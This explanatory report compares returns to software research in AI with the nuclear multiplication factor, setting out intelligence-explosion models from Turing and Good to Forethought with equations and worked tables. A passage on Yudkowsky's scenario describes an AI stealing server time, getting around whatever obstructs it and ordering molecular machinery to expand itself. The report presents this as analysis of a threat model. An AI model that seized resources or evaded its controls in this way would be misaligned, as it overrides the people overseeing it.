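# Returns to software research compared with the neutron multiplication factor

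## Chain reactions, intelligence explosions and the origin of the comparison

The neutron multiplication factor (k) is the average number of neutrons that each neutron in a nuclear chain reaction gives rise to in the next generation. The reaction dies away when k is below 1, holds steady when k equals 1 and grows when k is above 1. Researchers who model the future of artificial intelligence (AI) use a number with a similar threshold, the returns to software research (r), which is the number of times AI software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. In their models, progress in AI can feed on itself and accelerate when r is above 1. People noticed long before these models existed that thought, like fission, can feed on itself. Alan Turing compared minds to atomic piles, an early name for nuclear reactors, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), and writers on self-improving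 AI still use the comparison.

### Fission and the multiplication factor

Fission is the splitting of an atomic nucleus into smaller nuclei. The US Department of Energy's *DOE Explains...Nuclear Fission* credits its discovery in 1938 to Otto Hahn, Lise Meitner and Fritz Strassmann, who bombarded elements with neutrons. When an atom of uranium-235, a form of uranium that splits easily, absorbs a neutron, it becomes unstable and splits into two lighter atoms. This releases heat and, according to the Department of Energy, two or three more neutrons, which may split other uranium atoms. A series of such fissions is a chain reaction.

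The course of a chain reaction depends on how many of the new neutrons cause another fission. A training page of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a neutron "generation" as the life of a group of neutrons from birth to the moment when they cause fission and produce new ones. Many neutrons are lost before they cause fission. *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory*, a Department of Energy training textbook, follows 1,000 neutrons through one generation in a reactor that works with slowed-down neutrons. A few cause fission while they are still fast, which raises the number to 1,040. Of these, 140 leak out of the core before they have slowed, and uranium-238, the more common and less useful form of the metal, captures 180 as they slow. Another 100 leak out after slowing, and materials other than fuel absorb 125. The fuel absorbs the remaining 495, and the resulting fissions release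 1,000 new neutrons, the same number as at the start, so k is exactly 1 in this reactor.

The textbook formally defines k as the number of neutrons that fission produces in one generation divided by the number that the previous generation lost through absorption and leakage. Every neutron eventually leaks out or is absorbed, so the number lost from a generation equals its size. The definition therefore reduces to the simpler one in the university textbook chapter *Neutron multiplication factor*, which divides the number of neutrons in generation n + 1 by the number in generation n. One neutron can split at most one nucleus, and a uranium-235 nucleus split by a slow neutron releases 2.42 neutrons on average, so k could not exceed 2.42 in a reactor running on that fuel and slow neutrons, even if every neutron caused a fission.

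The value of k depends on the reactor's size as well as its material. The larger the reactor, the smaller the share of neutrons that escape through its surface. A small heap of uranium can therefore have k below 1 while a larger heap of the same material has k above 1, even though the individual atoms are no different. The critical size, at which k equals 1, is somewhere between the two.

If k stays the same from one generation to the next, the number of neutrons after n generations follows by repeated multiplication:

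N = N₀ × kⁿ

where N₀ is the number at the start. Beginning with 1,000 neutrons, the formula gives these populations:

| Generations elapsed | k = 0.9 (subcritical) | k = 1 (critical) | k = 1.1 (supercritical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 900 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 2 | 810 | 1,000 | 1,210 |
| 5 | 590 | 1,000 | 1,611 |
| 10 | 349 | 1,000 | 2,594 |

A chain reaction is subcritical when k is below 1, critical when k equals 1, and supercritical when k is above 1. Nuclear engineers usually keep the word "critical" for the steady state at k = 1, but in ordinary speech and some writing about AI it covers any k of 1 or more. In a supercritical reaction, the neutron population grows exponentially, rising by the same percentage in every generation. Its doubling time is therefore constant, at about seven generations when k = 1.1.

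The exponent n counts generations, which can be short or long, so two piles with the same k can grow at very different speeds. In the Department of Energy textbook's example, k is 1.002 and 1,000 neutrons become only 1,105 after fifty generations. But a neutron may live for as little as one ten-millionth of a second, according to the IAEA, so those fifty generations could take five millionths of a second.

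### Good's intelligence explosion

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, named the intelligence explosion and set out the argument for it. Irving John Good was a statistician who had worked with Turing on early computer designs. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. He argued that since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines. There would then "unquestionably" be an explosion of intelligence, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

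Good thought that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be a short step from an extraordinary one. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of average intelligence would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that, if one could be built, an ultraintelligent machine could be built for twice the cost. He gave no calculation for this and called the whole paper speculative.

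The argument depends on a step that Good left implicit. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* spells it out: one AI system creates a better one, which creates a better one again, and so on. Repetition alone does not produce an explosion, as a simple calculation (not Good's) shows. Suppose the first redesign improves the machine by one unit on some scale, and each later redesign adds 0.9 times as much as the one before. The machines keep improving forever, but the total improvement never reaches ten units. If each redesign instead adds 1.1 times as much as the one before, the total passes ten units at the eighth redesign and grows without limit. Both series fit the premise that every machine can design a better one, but only the second produces the explosion that Good said would "unquestionably" follow.

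Good also pictured the machine improving itself "by acquiring new equipment". People who work on the question now distinguish hardware from software. Hardware means the chips and the data centres that house them. Software means the algorithms, training methods and code that turn computing power into useful work, and the level of AI software is how much cognitive work it gets out of a fixed amount of hardware. Getting better chips requires designing them, building or refitting a factory, and shipping the product. A better algorithm can run on machines already installed, although a new training method helps only once somebody has trained a system with it. This difference motivates the narrower idea of a software intelligence explosion, which is the idea r applies to: a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress from software improvements alone, with the hardware held fixed.

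### Turing's pile of ideas

Turing used the atomic pile comparison fifteen years before Good's paper, and for a different purpose. He was answering an objection he took from Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1842 that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer, could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing allowed that one might say a person can inject an idea into a machine, which will respond for a while and then fall quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. In a second simile, he said the machine might be like an atomic pile of less than critical size, and the injected idea like a neutron that enters from outside. The neutron causes a disturbance that eventually dies away. If the pile is big enough, however, the disturbance will very likely go on increasing until it destroys the pile.

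Turing thought that human minds show something similar. Most seemed to him to be subcritical, meaning that an idea presented to such a mind produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. A smallish proportion are supercritical, and an idea presented to one of these may lead to a whole theory made up of secondary, tertiary and more remote ideas. He judged animal minds to be very definitely subcritical, and then asked, "Can a machine be made to be supercritical?"

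Turing's comparison follows the physics more closely than many later ones. He specified what multiplies (ideas) and the relevant ratio (ideas produced in response to each idea), which has the same form as k. But his supercritical mind produces more and more ideas without getting better at producing them, just as a supercritical pile keeps multiplying neutrons at the same k. Elsewhere in the paper, Turing said that a machine might help to make up its own programmes and might modify them after observing the results of its own behaviour, though he did not connect this with the pile. He described the pile simile and another about the skins of an onion as "recitations tending to produce belief", not as convincing arguments.

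### Yudkowsky's three cases

The comparison between a nuclear pile and self-improving machines comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. In an earlier blog post, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he had used the pile to show how differently a chain reaction behaves when k is just under 1 and when it is just over 1, and he called the analogy to self-improving AI "inexact". In a companion post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a man tries to explain compound interest to a friend by pointing to fission. The friend buys a $10,000 bond and plans to spend the $500 it pays each year. He earns a return but has no chain reaction, because he doesn't reinvest the interest.

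The 2013 report is also about reinvestment. Yudkowsky quotes Good's paragraph (stopping just before the proviso about docility) and argues that the open question is how much further cognitive work an AI gets back when it puts its cognitive work into improving its own cognition. He borrows a formulation from the philosopher David Chalmers, who saw the key issue as whether a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems that the improved mind can design. To illustrate the question, Yudkowsky describes the first human-made pile to sustain a chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in December 1942. He writes that one might think of k as the "return on investment" for neutrons. He then lays out three positions in the debate over AI, each with a metaphorical value of k, an argument for it and a scenario.

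If k is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". The argument is that most interesting problems in computer science need exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance, because the space of possible solutions is exponentially vast and the easiest ones are found first. An AI that spends an amount of work w on improving itself therefore gains only about log(w). If it adds that gain to w and tries again, it gets log(w + log(w)), and the sequence settles almost at once. For example, if w is one million and the logarithms are base ten, the first return is 6 and the second is 6.000003. In the accompanying scenario, engineers build an artificial John von Neumann, the mathematician, and find that it is not worth the money, because millions of copies achieve only logarithmically more than one. Chip-making stalls for lack of customers, and life goes on much as before.

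The "intelligence combustion" scenario corresponds to k slightly above 1. Growth speeds up gradually until the world economy takes somewhere between a month and a year to double. Yudkowsky attributes this outlook to the economist Robin Hanson, while noting that Hanson had not confirmed the description. World economic growth has been roughly exponential for many decades, and the world economy is already a system of clever agents who reinvest what they discover. On this view, nothing suggests that a change from carbon to silicon will alter the pattern. A single AI would also contribute little compared with seven billion people, so for some time the world economy's work on AI would matter more than any one AI's work on itself.

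The analogy with physics is loose here. In a pile, any constant k above 1 gives exponential growth, whether it is 1.0006 or 2.3, so exponential growth in an economy cannot by itself show that the economy's k is close to 1. One would also need to know how long a generation lasts in an economy, and the argument does not include that information.

The "intelligence explosion" proper is the case that Yudkowsky labels "prompt k" well above 1. Fission releases most neutrons immediately (prompt neutrons) and a small fraction later (delayed neutrons). A chain reaction that can grow on prompt neutrons alone grows far faster than one that also needs the delayed ones. "Well above 1" is relative, since k in a nuclear explosion might be about 2.3, which nuclear engineers consider vast. Yudkowsky's argument starts from human evolution. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus*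 to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so larger gains in cognition did not require exponentially more time. Humanity's gains from farming, science and computers have compounded, but nobody could use them to get a bigger brain, faster neurons or better low-level mental algorithms. An AI could use its gains to improve its equivalents of all three, so he argues that its growth curve should rise sharply above the human one.

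In the scenario, the first AI to get sustained returns of this kind improves quickly by rewriting its software, or by buying or stealing time on more servers. This improvement is "prompt" because it does not need to wait for new chip factories. By the time those gains run out, the AI can design molecular machinery, which it orders by email from laboratories that synthesise proteins. It then builds faster processors for itself.

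The evolutionary evidence only weakly supports the conclusion drawn from it, and Yudkowsky calls his summary of it "incredibly oversimplified". The difficulty of improving apes' abilities through natural selection is relevant to AI only if engineers, or AI systems doing their work, face a similar curve of difficulty. The argument for a fizzle has a similar weakness, because it applies a property of certain search problems to research as a whole. Yudkowsky places the three cases on a spectrum that combines several independent dimensions into one, and he says that the steps from argument to scenario are also open to dispute.

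Yudkowsky also says explicitly how much the pile is supposed to prove. A footnote states that "No argument by analogy is intended"; uranium atoms are not intelligent, and he uses the pile as a simple process to begin with before moving to a more complicated one. The main text gives two reasons for caution. The first is that Fermi understood neutrons and uranium well enough to calculate between which two layers of bricks his pile would become self-sustaining, whereas nobody understands nearly as well how hard it is to improve a mind by adding resources or changing its algorithms. At most, Yudkowsky hoped, one might settle the coarser question of whether the reaction takes off at all. The second is that uranium bricks will not push out a neutron-absorbing rod, while an AI with a goal may look for a way around whatever obstructs it. He therefore thought that an AI's growth resembled a problem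 in economics more than one in physics, and chose his title accordingly.

Yudkowsky's disclaimer should be taken literally, because his three values of k are labels. The k of a real pile is based on a neutron count, but he does not specify what one would count in an AI, or over what period, to get 0.9 or 1.1. Anyone trying to calculate such a value would first need the formal return-on-investment curves that the closing part of the report calls for.

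### Grace's clarification

Katja Grace's *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015) compares AI progress to a single nuclear pile, which goes quickly from almost inert to extremely reactive as someone adds fissile material. By analogy, little may happen as AI systems become more intelligent until they reach a level at which improvements set off further improvements, faster than the human work that brought the systems there. Readers could easily confuse this comparison with the sudden jump in explosive power that nuclear weapons brought, which Grace says is unrelated. In 1940 nobody had ever made an explosive twice as effective as TNT; by 1945 the best one was 4,500 times as potent as TNT, and by 1960 it was five million times as potent.

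Grace also considered whether the two kinds of suddenness might be connected. Chain reactions alone cannot account for the jump in explosive power, because older explosives also use chain reactions, chemical rather than nuclear. The jump came from a switch between two natural sources of energy of very different scale, with nothing in between, and Grace saw no obvious counterpart to that in AI. Critical mass is a better candidate, but it explains only a tiny part of the jump. A small amount of uranium does not explode at all, which may be why there were no weak early atom bombs. However, nobody knew that concentrating fissile uranium was important until after the discovery of fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear detonation. Even if the weapons had grown stronger gradually over those years, the period would still have contained about a thousand years of progress at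 the historical rate.

Grace ruled out using the history of the bomb as evidence that AI will arrive abruptly, but she left open that the analogy with a single pile might be important. Her restatement also shows how much the analogy had changed since 1950. Turing compared ideas to neutrons, while Yudkowsky's report describes cognitive work being invested and returned. Grace writes of adding intelligence to a pile of intelligence, which puts intelligence in the place of the uranium and makes improvements the reaction.

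The comparison is still in use, but its emphasis has shifted from the threshold to the speed. In *Delayed Neutrons*, Pesce (2026) argues that AI that improves AI remains governable, as a reactor does, because certain delays slow the cycle to a pace at which human institutions can act. He warns that those delays are eroding.

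## Returns to software research and the threshold at one

The returns to software research (r) are the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, March 2025) uses this definition, which measures the steepness of one of the return curves that Yudkowsky called for. If r is 2, doubling cumulative research doubles software twice, to four times its earlier level. If r is 0.5, cumulative research must quadruple for software to double once.

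The definition uses cumulative research because doubling a field's workforce does not immediately double its technology. The definition does not depend on who does the research, so Forethought can estimate r from the record of human researchers and then ask what the same r would imply once AI systems do all the work.

### The papers example

Forethought illustrates the threshold with an example in which AI researchers write papers. The hardware is fixed and can initially run one AI researcher, which can do every task in software research and writes one paper a month. The papers reduce the computing power each researcher needs without making any of them more productive, so when efficiency doubles, the same hardware can run twice as many.

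The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. The outcome then depends on how fast the number of papers needed for each doubling rises. In the table below, that number triples each time in the fizzle case, doubles in the steady case and grows by half in the explosion case.

| Doubling | AI researchers at work | Fizzle | Steady growth | Explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
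| 2nd | 2 | 6 papers, 3 months | 4 papers, 2 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 8 papers, 2 months | 4.5 papers, 1.13 months |
| 4th | 8 | 54 papers, 6.75 months | 16 papers, 2 months | 6.75 papers, 0.84 months |

In the fizzle, the work triples while the workforce only doubles, so each doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the one before. Software never stops improving, but ten doublings take almost 19 years. In the explosion, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and ten of them fit into about seven and a half months. In fact the whole endless series of doublings adds up to a finite time:

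2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + … = 2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8 months

Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date is called singular. No real process can do this, and Forethought expects physical limits to slow progress first. The example must therefore stop applying by the eight-month mark, and it does not predict what happens then.

In each case, r is calculated from the cumulative number of papers, including those written before the example begins. The arithmetic is simplest if the fizzle starts with one paper and the explosion with four. The fizzle's total then runs 1, 3, 9, 27, tripling each time software doubles. A tripling is 1.585 doublings (the base-2 logarithm of 3), so r is 1/1.585, or about 0.63. The explosion's total runs 4, 6, 9, 13.5, growing by a factor of 1.5 each time software doubles. That is 0.585 of a doubling, so r is 1/0.585, or about 1.71. With different starting totals, the first few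 ratios would differ, but they would approach the same values as papers accumulated. In the steady case, the total doubles whenever software does, so r is exactly 1.

Software can still improve quickly for a while when r is below one. If software doubles in the first month after AI systems take over the research and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Together, the five doublings improve software roughly thirtyfold in a little under a year. Forethought makes a rough comparison between this and the yearly gain that leading AI systems were making at the time from better software, better hardware and higher spending combined. If r is 3 instead, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and the fifth takes less than five days.

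### Deriving the threshold

The papers example is a special case of an equation from semi-endogenous growth theory. This is a branch of economics in which research drives growth but gets steadily harder, so that constant growth needs more and more researchers. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a paper from August of that year, applies the equation to AI. In its simplest form, with A for the level of software, it is:

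dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

The symbols have these meanings:

- dA/dt is the speed at which software improves, in units of A per month or year.
- δ (delta) is a constant that makes the units agree. It affects how fast everything happens but has no effect on the threshold.
- R is the research input, the amount of research labour applied to software at a given moment.
- λ (lambda), the duplication parameter, measures how far more parallel research raises the pace. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make it only about 1.5 times as fast, because they partly repeat or wait for each other's work.
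- β (beta), the difficulty parameter, measures how fast further improvements get harder to find as software improves.

Dividing both sides by A turns the speed of improvement into a growth rate, which is a percentage per month or year:

growth rate = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

Suppose first that a human research team of constant size does the work. R is then constant, so the growth rate depends only on A^(−β). If β is positive, growth slows as software improves. Growth could accelerate only if β were negative, meaning that each advance made the next one easier. Forethought notes in a footnote that the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones gave the same condition in 2019 for technology to reach infinity in finite time.

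Now let AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, H. Since A measures cognitive work per unit of hardware, the research input is R = H × A. Putting this into the growth rate gives:

growth rate = δ × H^λ × A^(λ−β)

Since δ and H are constant, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). As software improves, the growth rate rises if λ is greater than β, falls if λ is smaller, and stays the same if they are equal. For positive β, λ is greater than β exactly when r = λ/β is above 1. With a constant human team, β had to be below zero for growth to accelerate, but with AI researchers and full automation it only has to be below λ.

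The next table splits the effect of one doubling of software into two parts. Doubling A makes further improvements harder to find, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−β). It also doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. The rows with λ = 1 are the cases from the papers example, where two researchers write twice as many papers as one. The other two rows use made-up values.

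| λ | β | r | Effect of greater difficulty | Effect of larger workforce | Net change in growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.585 | 0.63 | × 0.33 | × 2 | × 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | × 0.50 | × 2 | × 1 |
| 1 | 0.585 | 1.71 | × 0.67 | × 2 | × 1.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | × 0.57 | × 1.52 | × 0.87 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | × 0.71 | × 1.52 | × 1.07 |

Improvements get harder to find in every row, including those with r above 1. In those rows, the AI workforce grows fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty, but AI research still has diminishing returns. Someone who argues against a software intelligence explosion because the easy discoveries come first has given a reason for β to be positive, but still has to show that β is larger than λ.

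"Harder to find" refers to a paper's contribution as a percentage of the existing workforce. The phrase is easy to misread because this percentage can fall while the number of researchers added per paper rises. In the papers explosion, the first two papers make room for one more AI researcher, or half a researcher per paper, which is 50% of the existing workforce of one. The next three make room for two more, or two thirds of a researcher per paper, which is 33% of a workforce of two.

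### Why λ/β is the same r

The derivation produced a ratio of two parameters, while the definition of r counted doublings. The two agree if the research input grows by a steady percentage each year, as it roughly has in AI. Software can then grow steadily too, provided that the boost from extra research exactly offsets the extra difficulty:

λ × (growth rate of R) = β × (growth rate of A)

The growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research input is λ/β. When research input has grown at a steady rate for long enough, its cumulative total grows at the same rate, so λ/β is also the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research.

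This agreement depends on how the cumulative total doubles. If a team of constant size keeps working, duplication does not increase, and the equation implies 1/β doublings of software for each doubling of the total. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.8, that is 1.25, although r is only 0.75. Anyone who estimated r from the record of one small team over several decades could therefore predict an explosion where the equation gives a fizzle. This problem does not arise when λ is 1, as in the papers example.

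The duplication parameter, λ, also affects how sharply growth speeds up or slows down. Each doubling of software takes 2^(β−λ), or 2^(λ(1/r − 1)), times as long as the one before. With r at 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last if λ is 1, but 76% as long if λ is 0.6. Forethought uses 0.6 and says that it knows of no good evidence about the right value. If r is estimated from the ratio of the observed growth rates of research and software, the estimate does not require a separate value of λ, so an error in λ matters less for the direction of growth than for its pace.

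Growth is exactly steady only if r is exactly 1, which looks like an implausible coincidence. Forethought suggests that people might keep growth near that point anyway, by putting up barriers when progress seemed too fast and removing them when it seemed too slow, much as governments tightened and loosened restrictions during the COVID pandemic. But most such barriers would reduce the research input in the equation without changing λ or β, so people would have to keep tightening them if r stayed above 1.

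### Why expect this equation to hold

Forethought defends the assumption of a constant r in an appendix. Researchers tend to find the easier ideas first, so steady progress needs more and more work. A typical idea improves software by a percentage rather than a fixed amount, so a constant stream of ideas produces exponential growth. The work needed and the software need not grow at the same rate, so r allows one doubling of work to correspond to any number of doublings of software.

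Another argument starts from how widely problems vary in difficulty. If a field contains many separate problems, some of them thousands of times harder than others, each doubling of total effort might solve roughly the same number of new problems. If each solution also improves software by a similar percentage, each doubling of effort brings a similar number of software doublings. This resembles the argument for a fizzle that Yudkowsky described, but leads to a different conclusion. In that argument, an AI's output grew only as the logarithm of its work. Here the number of software doublings grows as the logarithm of effort, and each doubling adds more than the last. Logarithmic returns can therefore lead to a fizzle or an explosion, depending on what grows logarithmically.

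The empirical support comes mostly from outside AI. In industries from aircraft to shipbuilding, costs have fallen by a roughly constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. This pattern has held for decades for transistors and solar panels. It relates costs to production rather than research, but research spending on transistors and solar panels also grew exponentially. Across the economy, output per person grew at a roughly constant rate during the twentieth century while the number of researchers grew exponentially, as the semi-endogenous model predicts. Within AI, the efficiency of image recognition systems and language models has risen roughly exponentially, alongside the number of researchers and their funding.

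This evidence tests the equation only weakly. Any two exponential trends have a ratio, whether or not one caused the other. If software had improved mainly because researchers had more hardware to experiment on, dividing the two growth rates would still produce a number that looked like r, but we could not use it to predict what happens when the hardware stops growing. Forethought calls most of its evidence speculative or indirect. It considers the formulation more plausible than the main alternatives, but also one of the likelier places for a mistaken assumption to overturn the whole analysis. A constant r is also only a starting assumption, and in the August paper r falls as software approaches its limits.

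### One condition in several notations

Other authors write the same condition differently, and their numbers do not always mean the same thing. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use φ (phi) for the whole exponent on A, so φ = 1 − β. When research labour can readily replace computing power, their condition for explosive growth is φ + λ > 1. Substituting 1 − β for φ gives λ > β. They note that Erdil and colleagues had earlier written the condition as λ/(1−φ) > 1. Since 1 − φ = β, the fraction equals λ/β.

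A value of φ between 0 and 1 can mislead in the same way as an r above 1. Because the exponent is positive, better software makes further improvements easier to find in absolute terms, but percentage improvements still get harder to find whenever φ is below 1. The fraction fails if φ is above 1, because it turns negative even though growth would accelerate with a constant human team. The sum φ + λ still gives the right answer in that case, though Whitfill and Wu consider such a high φ fairly implausible.

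If R = H × A is substituted into the original equation without dividing by A, the speed of improvement, dA/dt, varies as A^(1+λ−β). Growth accelerates when this exponent, which equals φ + λ, is above 1. Because r has the same threshold, the exponent might naturally be called r too, but the two are different numbers. Before comparing values of "r", a reader needs to know whether each is the ratio or the exponent.

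Some versions also include the computing power that researchers need for experiments. Forethought gives research labour a weight α (alpha) between 0 and 1, and computing power the weight 1 − α. The quantity that must exceed 1 becomes λα/β, written r_cog in the web version of the paper and r in the PDF. Whitfill and Wu have an equivalent condition in which γ (gamma) is the weight on computing power, so α = 1 − γ. The table gives the value of each expression for λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 and, where it applies, a labour weight of 0.5.

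| Growth accelerates if | Where it appears | In terms of λ and β | Example value |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ/β > 1 | Equation above | λ/β | 1.2 |
| λ/(1−φ) > 1 | Erdil and colleagues | λ/β | 1.2 |
| φ + λ > 1 | Whitfill and Wu | 1 + λ − β | 1.1 |
| 1 + λ − β > 1 | Exponent on A under full automation | 1 + λ − β | 1.1 |
| λα/β > 1 | Forethought | αλ/β | 0.6 |
| φ + (1−γ)λ > 1 | Whitfill and Wu | 1 + αλ − β | 0.8 |

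The expressions without a weight on computing power are all above 1, and the two that include this weight are below 1. So with the same λ and β, the example is an explosion if labour is the only input that matters and a fizzle if experiments count for half.

### What counts as a doubling of software

In the paper's example, software doubles when the same hardware can run twice as many AI researchers. Many real improvements make AI more capable instead. OpenAI made ChatGPT by adapting GPT-3.5, an earlier language model, for dialogue and giving it a simple interface. ChatGPT was plainly more useful than the original, but no one could tell how many times software had doubled. Forethought thinks such gains in ability may have mattered more than gains in efficiency, so a measure that ignored them would miss much of the progress.

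It solves this by converting ability into efficiency. An improvement in ability counts as one doubling if it raises the AI's cognitive output as much as doubling its efficiency would. The August paper applies this to research, where an improvement doubles software if it speeds up AI progress as much as having twice as many parallel copies would. Suppose a lab's hardware can run 1,000 copies of either an old system or a new one, and 4,000 copies of the old system would advance AI research as fast as 1,000 copies of the new one. The new system then represents two doublings of software, even though the lab can run no more copies of it than of the old one.

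The same rule covers faster thinking. Forethought treats extra speed as more valuable than extra copies, because researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. In its calculation, with λ at 0.6 and labour weighted at half, running 30 times as many copies raises the pace of software progress 2.8 times, while making every copy think 30 times faster raises it 5.5 times. By the same formula, achieving that 5.5-fold increase through extra copies alone would take about 290 times as many.

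The most important conversion is from training efficiency to doublings of software. A method that halves the computing power needed to train a system of a given ability lets a developer train the same system with less computing power or use the saving to train a better one. OpenAI mostly did the first with GPT-3.5 Turbo, but developers usually prefer better systems. Forethought estimates that doubling training efficiency is worth about two doublings of software if the developer uses the gain to train a better system. Half a doubling comes from making a system of that ability cheaper to run, and the rest comes from what the better system can do. Small machine-learning experiments suggest a total of about 1.7 doublings, and studies of how people's productivity rises with their ability suggest about 2.5.

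If one doubling of training efficiency counts as two doublings of software, an r calculated from training efficiency has to be multiplied by two. The choice of conversion rate can therefore decide whether an estimate of r is above or below one, and Forethought's range, from 0.4 to 3.6, includes values on both sides.

Software has no standard unit comparable to the neutron, but the choice of unit for A does not affect r, because r depends only on ratios. If the present level of software is set at 1 and research raises it to 8, software has doubled three times. If the present level is set at 1,000, the same research raises it to 8,000, which is still three doublings.

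A deeper objection is that one could change the scale. Exponential growth becomes a straight line when plotted as a logarithm, so the claim that "intelligence" will grow exponentially has little content without a specified scale. For r, the equation R = H × A sets the scale, because a doubling of A has to mean a doubling of the research labour that AI can supply. The threshold would not stay at 1 if A were squared or replaced by its logarithm. For example, if A is replaced by training efficiency, and each doubling of efficiency yields two doublings of research labour, the measured r is halved, but the threshold also falls from 1 to 0.5, so the prediction is the same.

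The conversion is harder to defend, because it assumes that some number of copies of the old system could match the new one. Forethought acknowledges that it rests on speculative assumptions. For routine programming, it seems reasonable. But if a new system can find a proof or a research direction that the old one would never find, no number of copies will match it on that task, and the improvement cannot be expressed as a finite number of doublings. The conversion rate may also change as research changes, because extra copies are more useful while there are many small experiments to run than once progress depends on choosing the right one.

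## Which quantity in AI research corresponds to the neutrons

The quantity in AI research that corresponds to the number of neutrons is a percentage gain in software, not the number of AI researchers. If one generation contains 1,000 neutrons, the next contains k × 1,000, where k is the multiplication factor. In the same way, r multiplies the percentage gain in software on each trip around the feedback loop. No published source seems to set out the whole correspondence, so the steps that lead to it are this report's own derivation from the two sets of equations.

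### Why AI researchers are not the neutrons

Descriptions of the feedback loop often resemble descriptions of a growing population. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at AI research, and this workforce builds better AI systems. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates AI's capability, the share of AI research tasks it can perform, from its efficiency, the research output per unit of computing power on the tasks it has taken over. The paper likens efficiency gains to population growth among automated researchers. Forethought notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a model in which A measures efficiency describes a "labour explosion" and does not model the growth of intelligence itself.

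The papers example shows why r cannot be the multiplication factor of this population. In its steady case, r is exactly 1, yet the number of AI researchers doubles every two months, growing from one to eight in six months. A neutron population with k = 1 would stay the same size. In the fizzle, r is about 0.63. A neutron population with that k would shrink by more than a third each generation, but the number of AI researchers still grows from one to eight in nine and a half months.

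One could define a different multiplication factor for AI researchers by dividing their number at the end of a period by their number at the start. Over two months, that factor is 2 in the steady case. It would also be above 1 in the fizzle and the explosion, because improvements to software are not lost and the same hardware never has to run fewer researchers than before. The factor would fall towards 1 in a fizzle and keep rising in an explosion, so one would need to know how it was changing to tell the cases apart. Neutrons are different because each one soon leaks out or is absorbed by a nucleus, so a neutron population has to replace itself entirely in each generation to stay the same size.

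### The chain of percentage gains

Suppose that AI systems do all software research, and that their developer permanently adds 1% to the research input by buying 1% more hardware. If we ignore the feedback for now, the extra input in the standard equation raises software's growth rate by λ%, so software pulls ahead of its old path. Each 1% of lead also makes further improvements harder to find, which lowers the growth rate by β%. The lead stops widening when these two effects cancel, so in the long run 1% more research input yields r% more software, where r = λ/β.

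The feedback now adds to this. Research input is hardware multiplied by software (R = H × A), so r% more software means r% more AI labour on the same machines. By the same reasoning, r% more labour yields r × r, or r², percent more software. That means r²% more labour, which yields r³% more software, and so on. The total gain in software, in percent, is:

r + r² + r³ + … = r / (1 − r), if r is below 1

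The table shows the first five rounds for three values of r.

| Round | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.70% | 1% | 1.20% |
| 2nd | 0.49% | 1% | 1.44% |
| 3rd | 0.34% | 1% | 1.73% |
| 4th | 0.24% | 1% | 2.07% |
| 5th | 0.17% | 1% | 2.49% |
| Total after five rounds | 1.94% | 5% | 8.93% |
| Total after endless rounds | 2.33% | no limit | no limit |

A single neutron released into a pile with k = 0.7 leads on average to 0.7 neutrons in the next generation, 0.49 in the one after that and 0.34 in the third, which are the numbers in the first column. In this chain, r corresponds to k, and the gain from each round corresponds to the number of neutrons in each generation. Software keeps the gains from earlier rounds, so the running total corresponds to all the neutrons that the first one has led to so far, including those that have since disappeared.

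Solving the equation directly gives the same total as the series. When r is below 1, the level of software eventually varies as H^(λ/(β−λ)), and λ/(β−λ) equals r/(1−r). If λ is 1 and r is 0.7, increasing hardware by 1% eventually increases software by 2.33%.

However, the rounds are less real than neutron generations. They are a way of adding up an effect and have no definite length. In the equation, they all go on at once, and each gradually approaches its full size. Adding percentages also works only while they are small. When r is 1 or more, the total soon becomes too large for this approximation, and one needs the full equation to work out how software grows. The chain also assumes that AI does all the research. If people still do part of it, r% more software adds less than r% to the research input, so each round is weaker.

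### Published numbers with the same form

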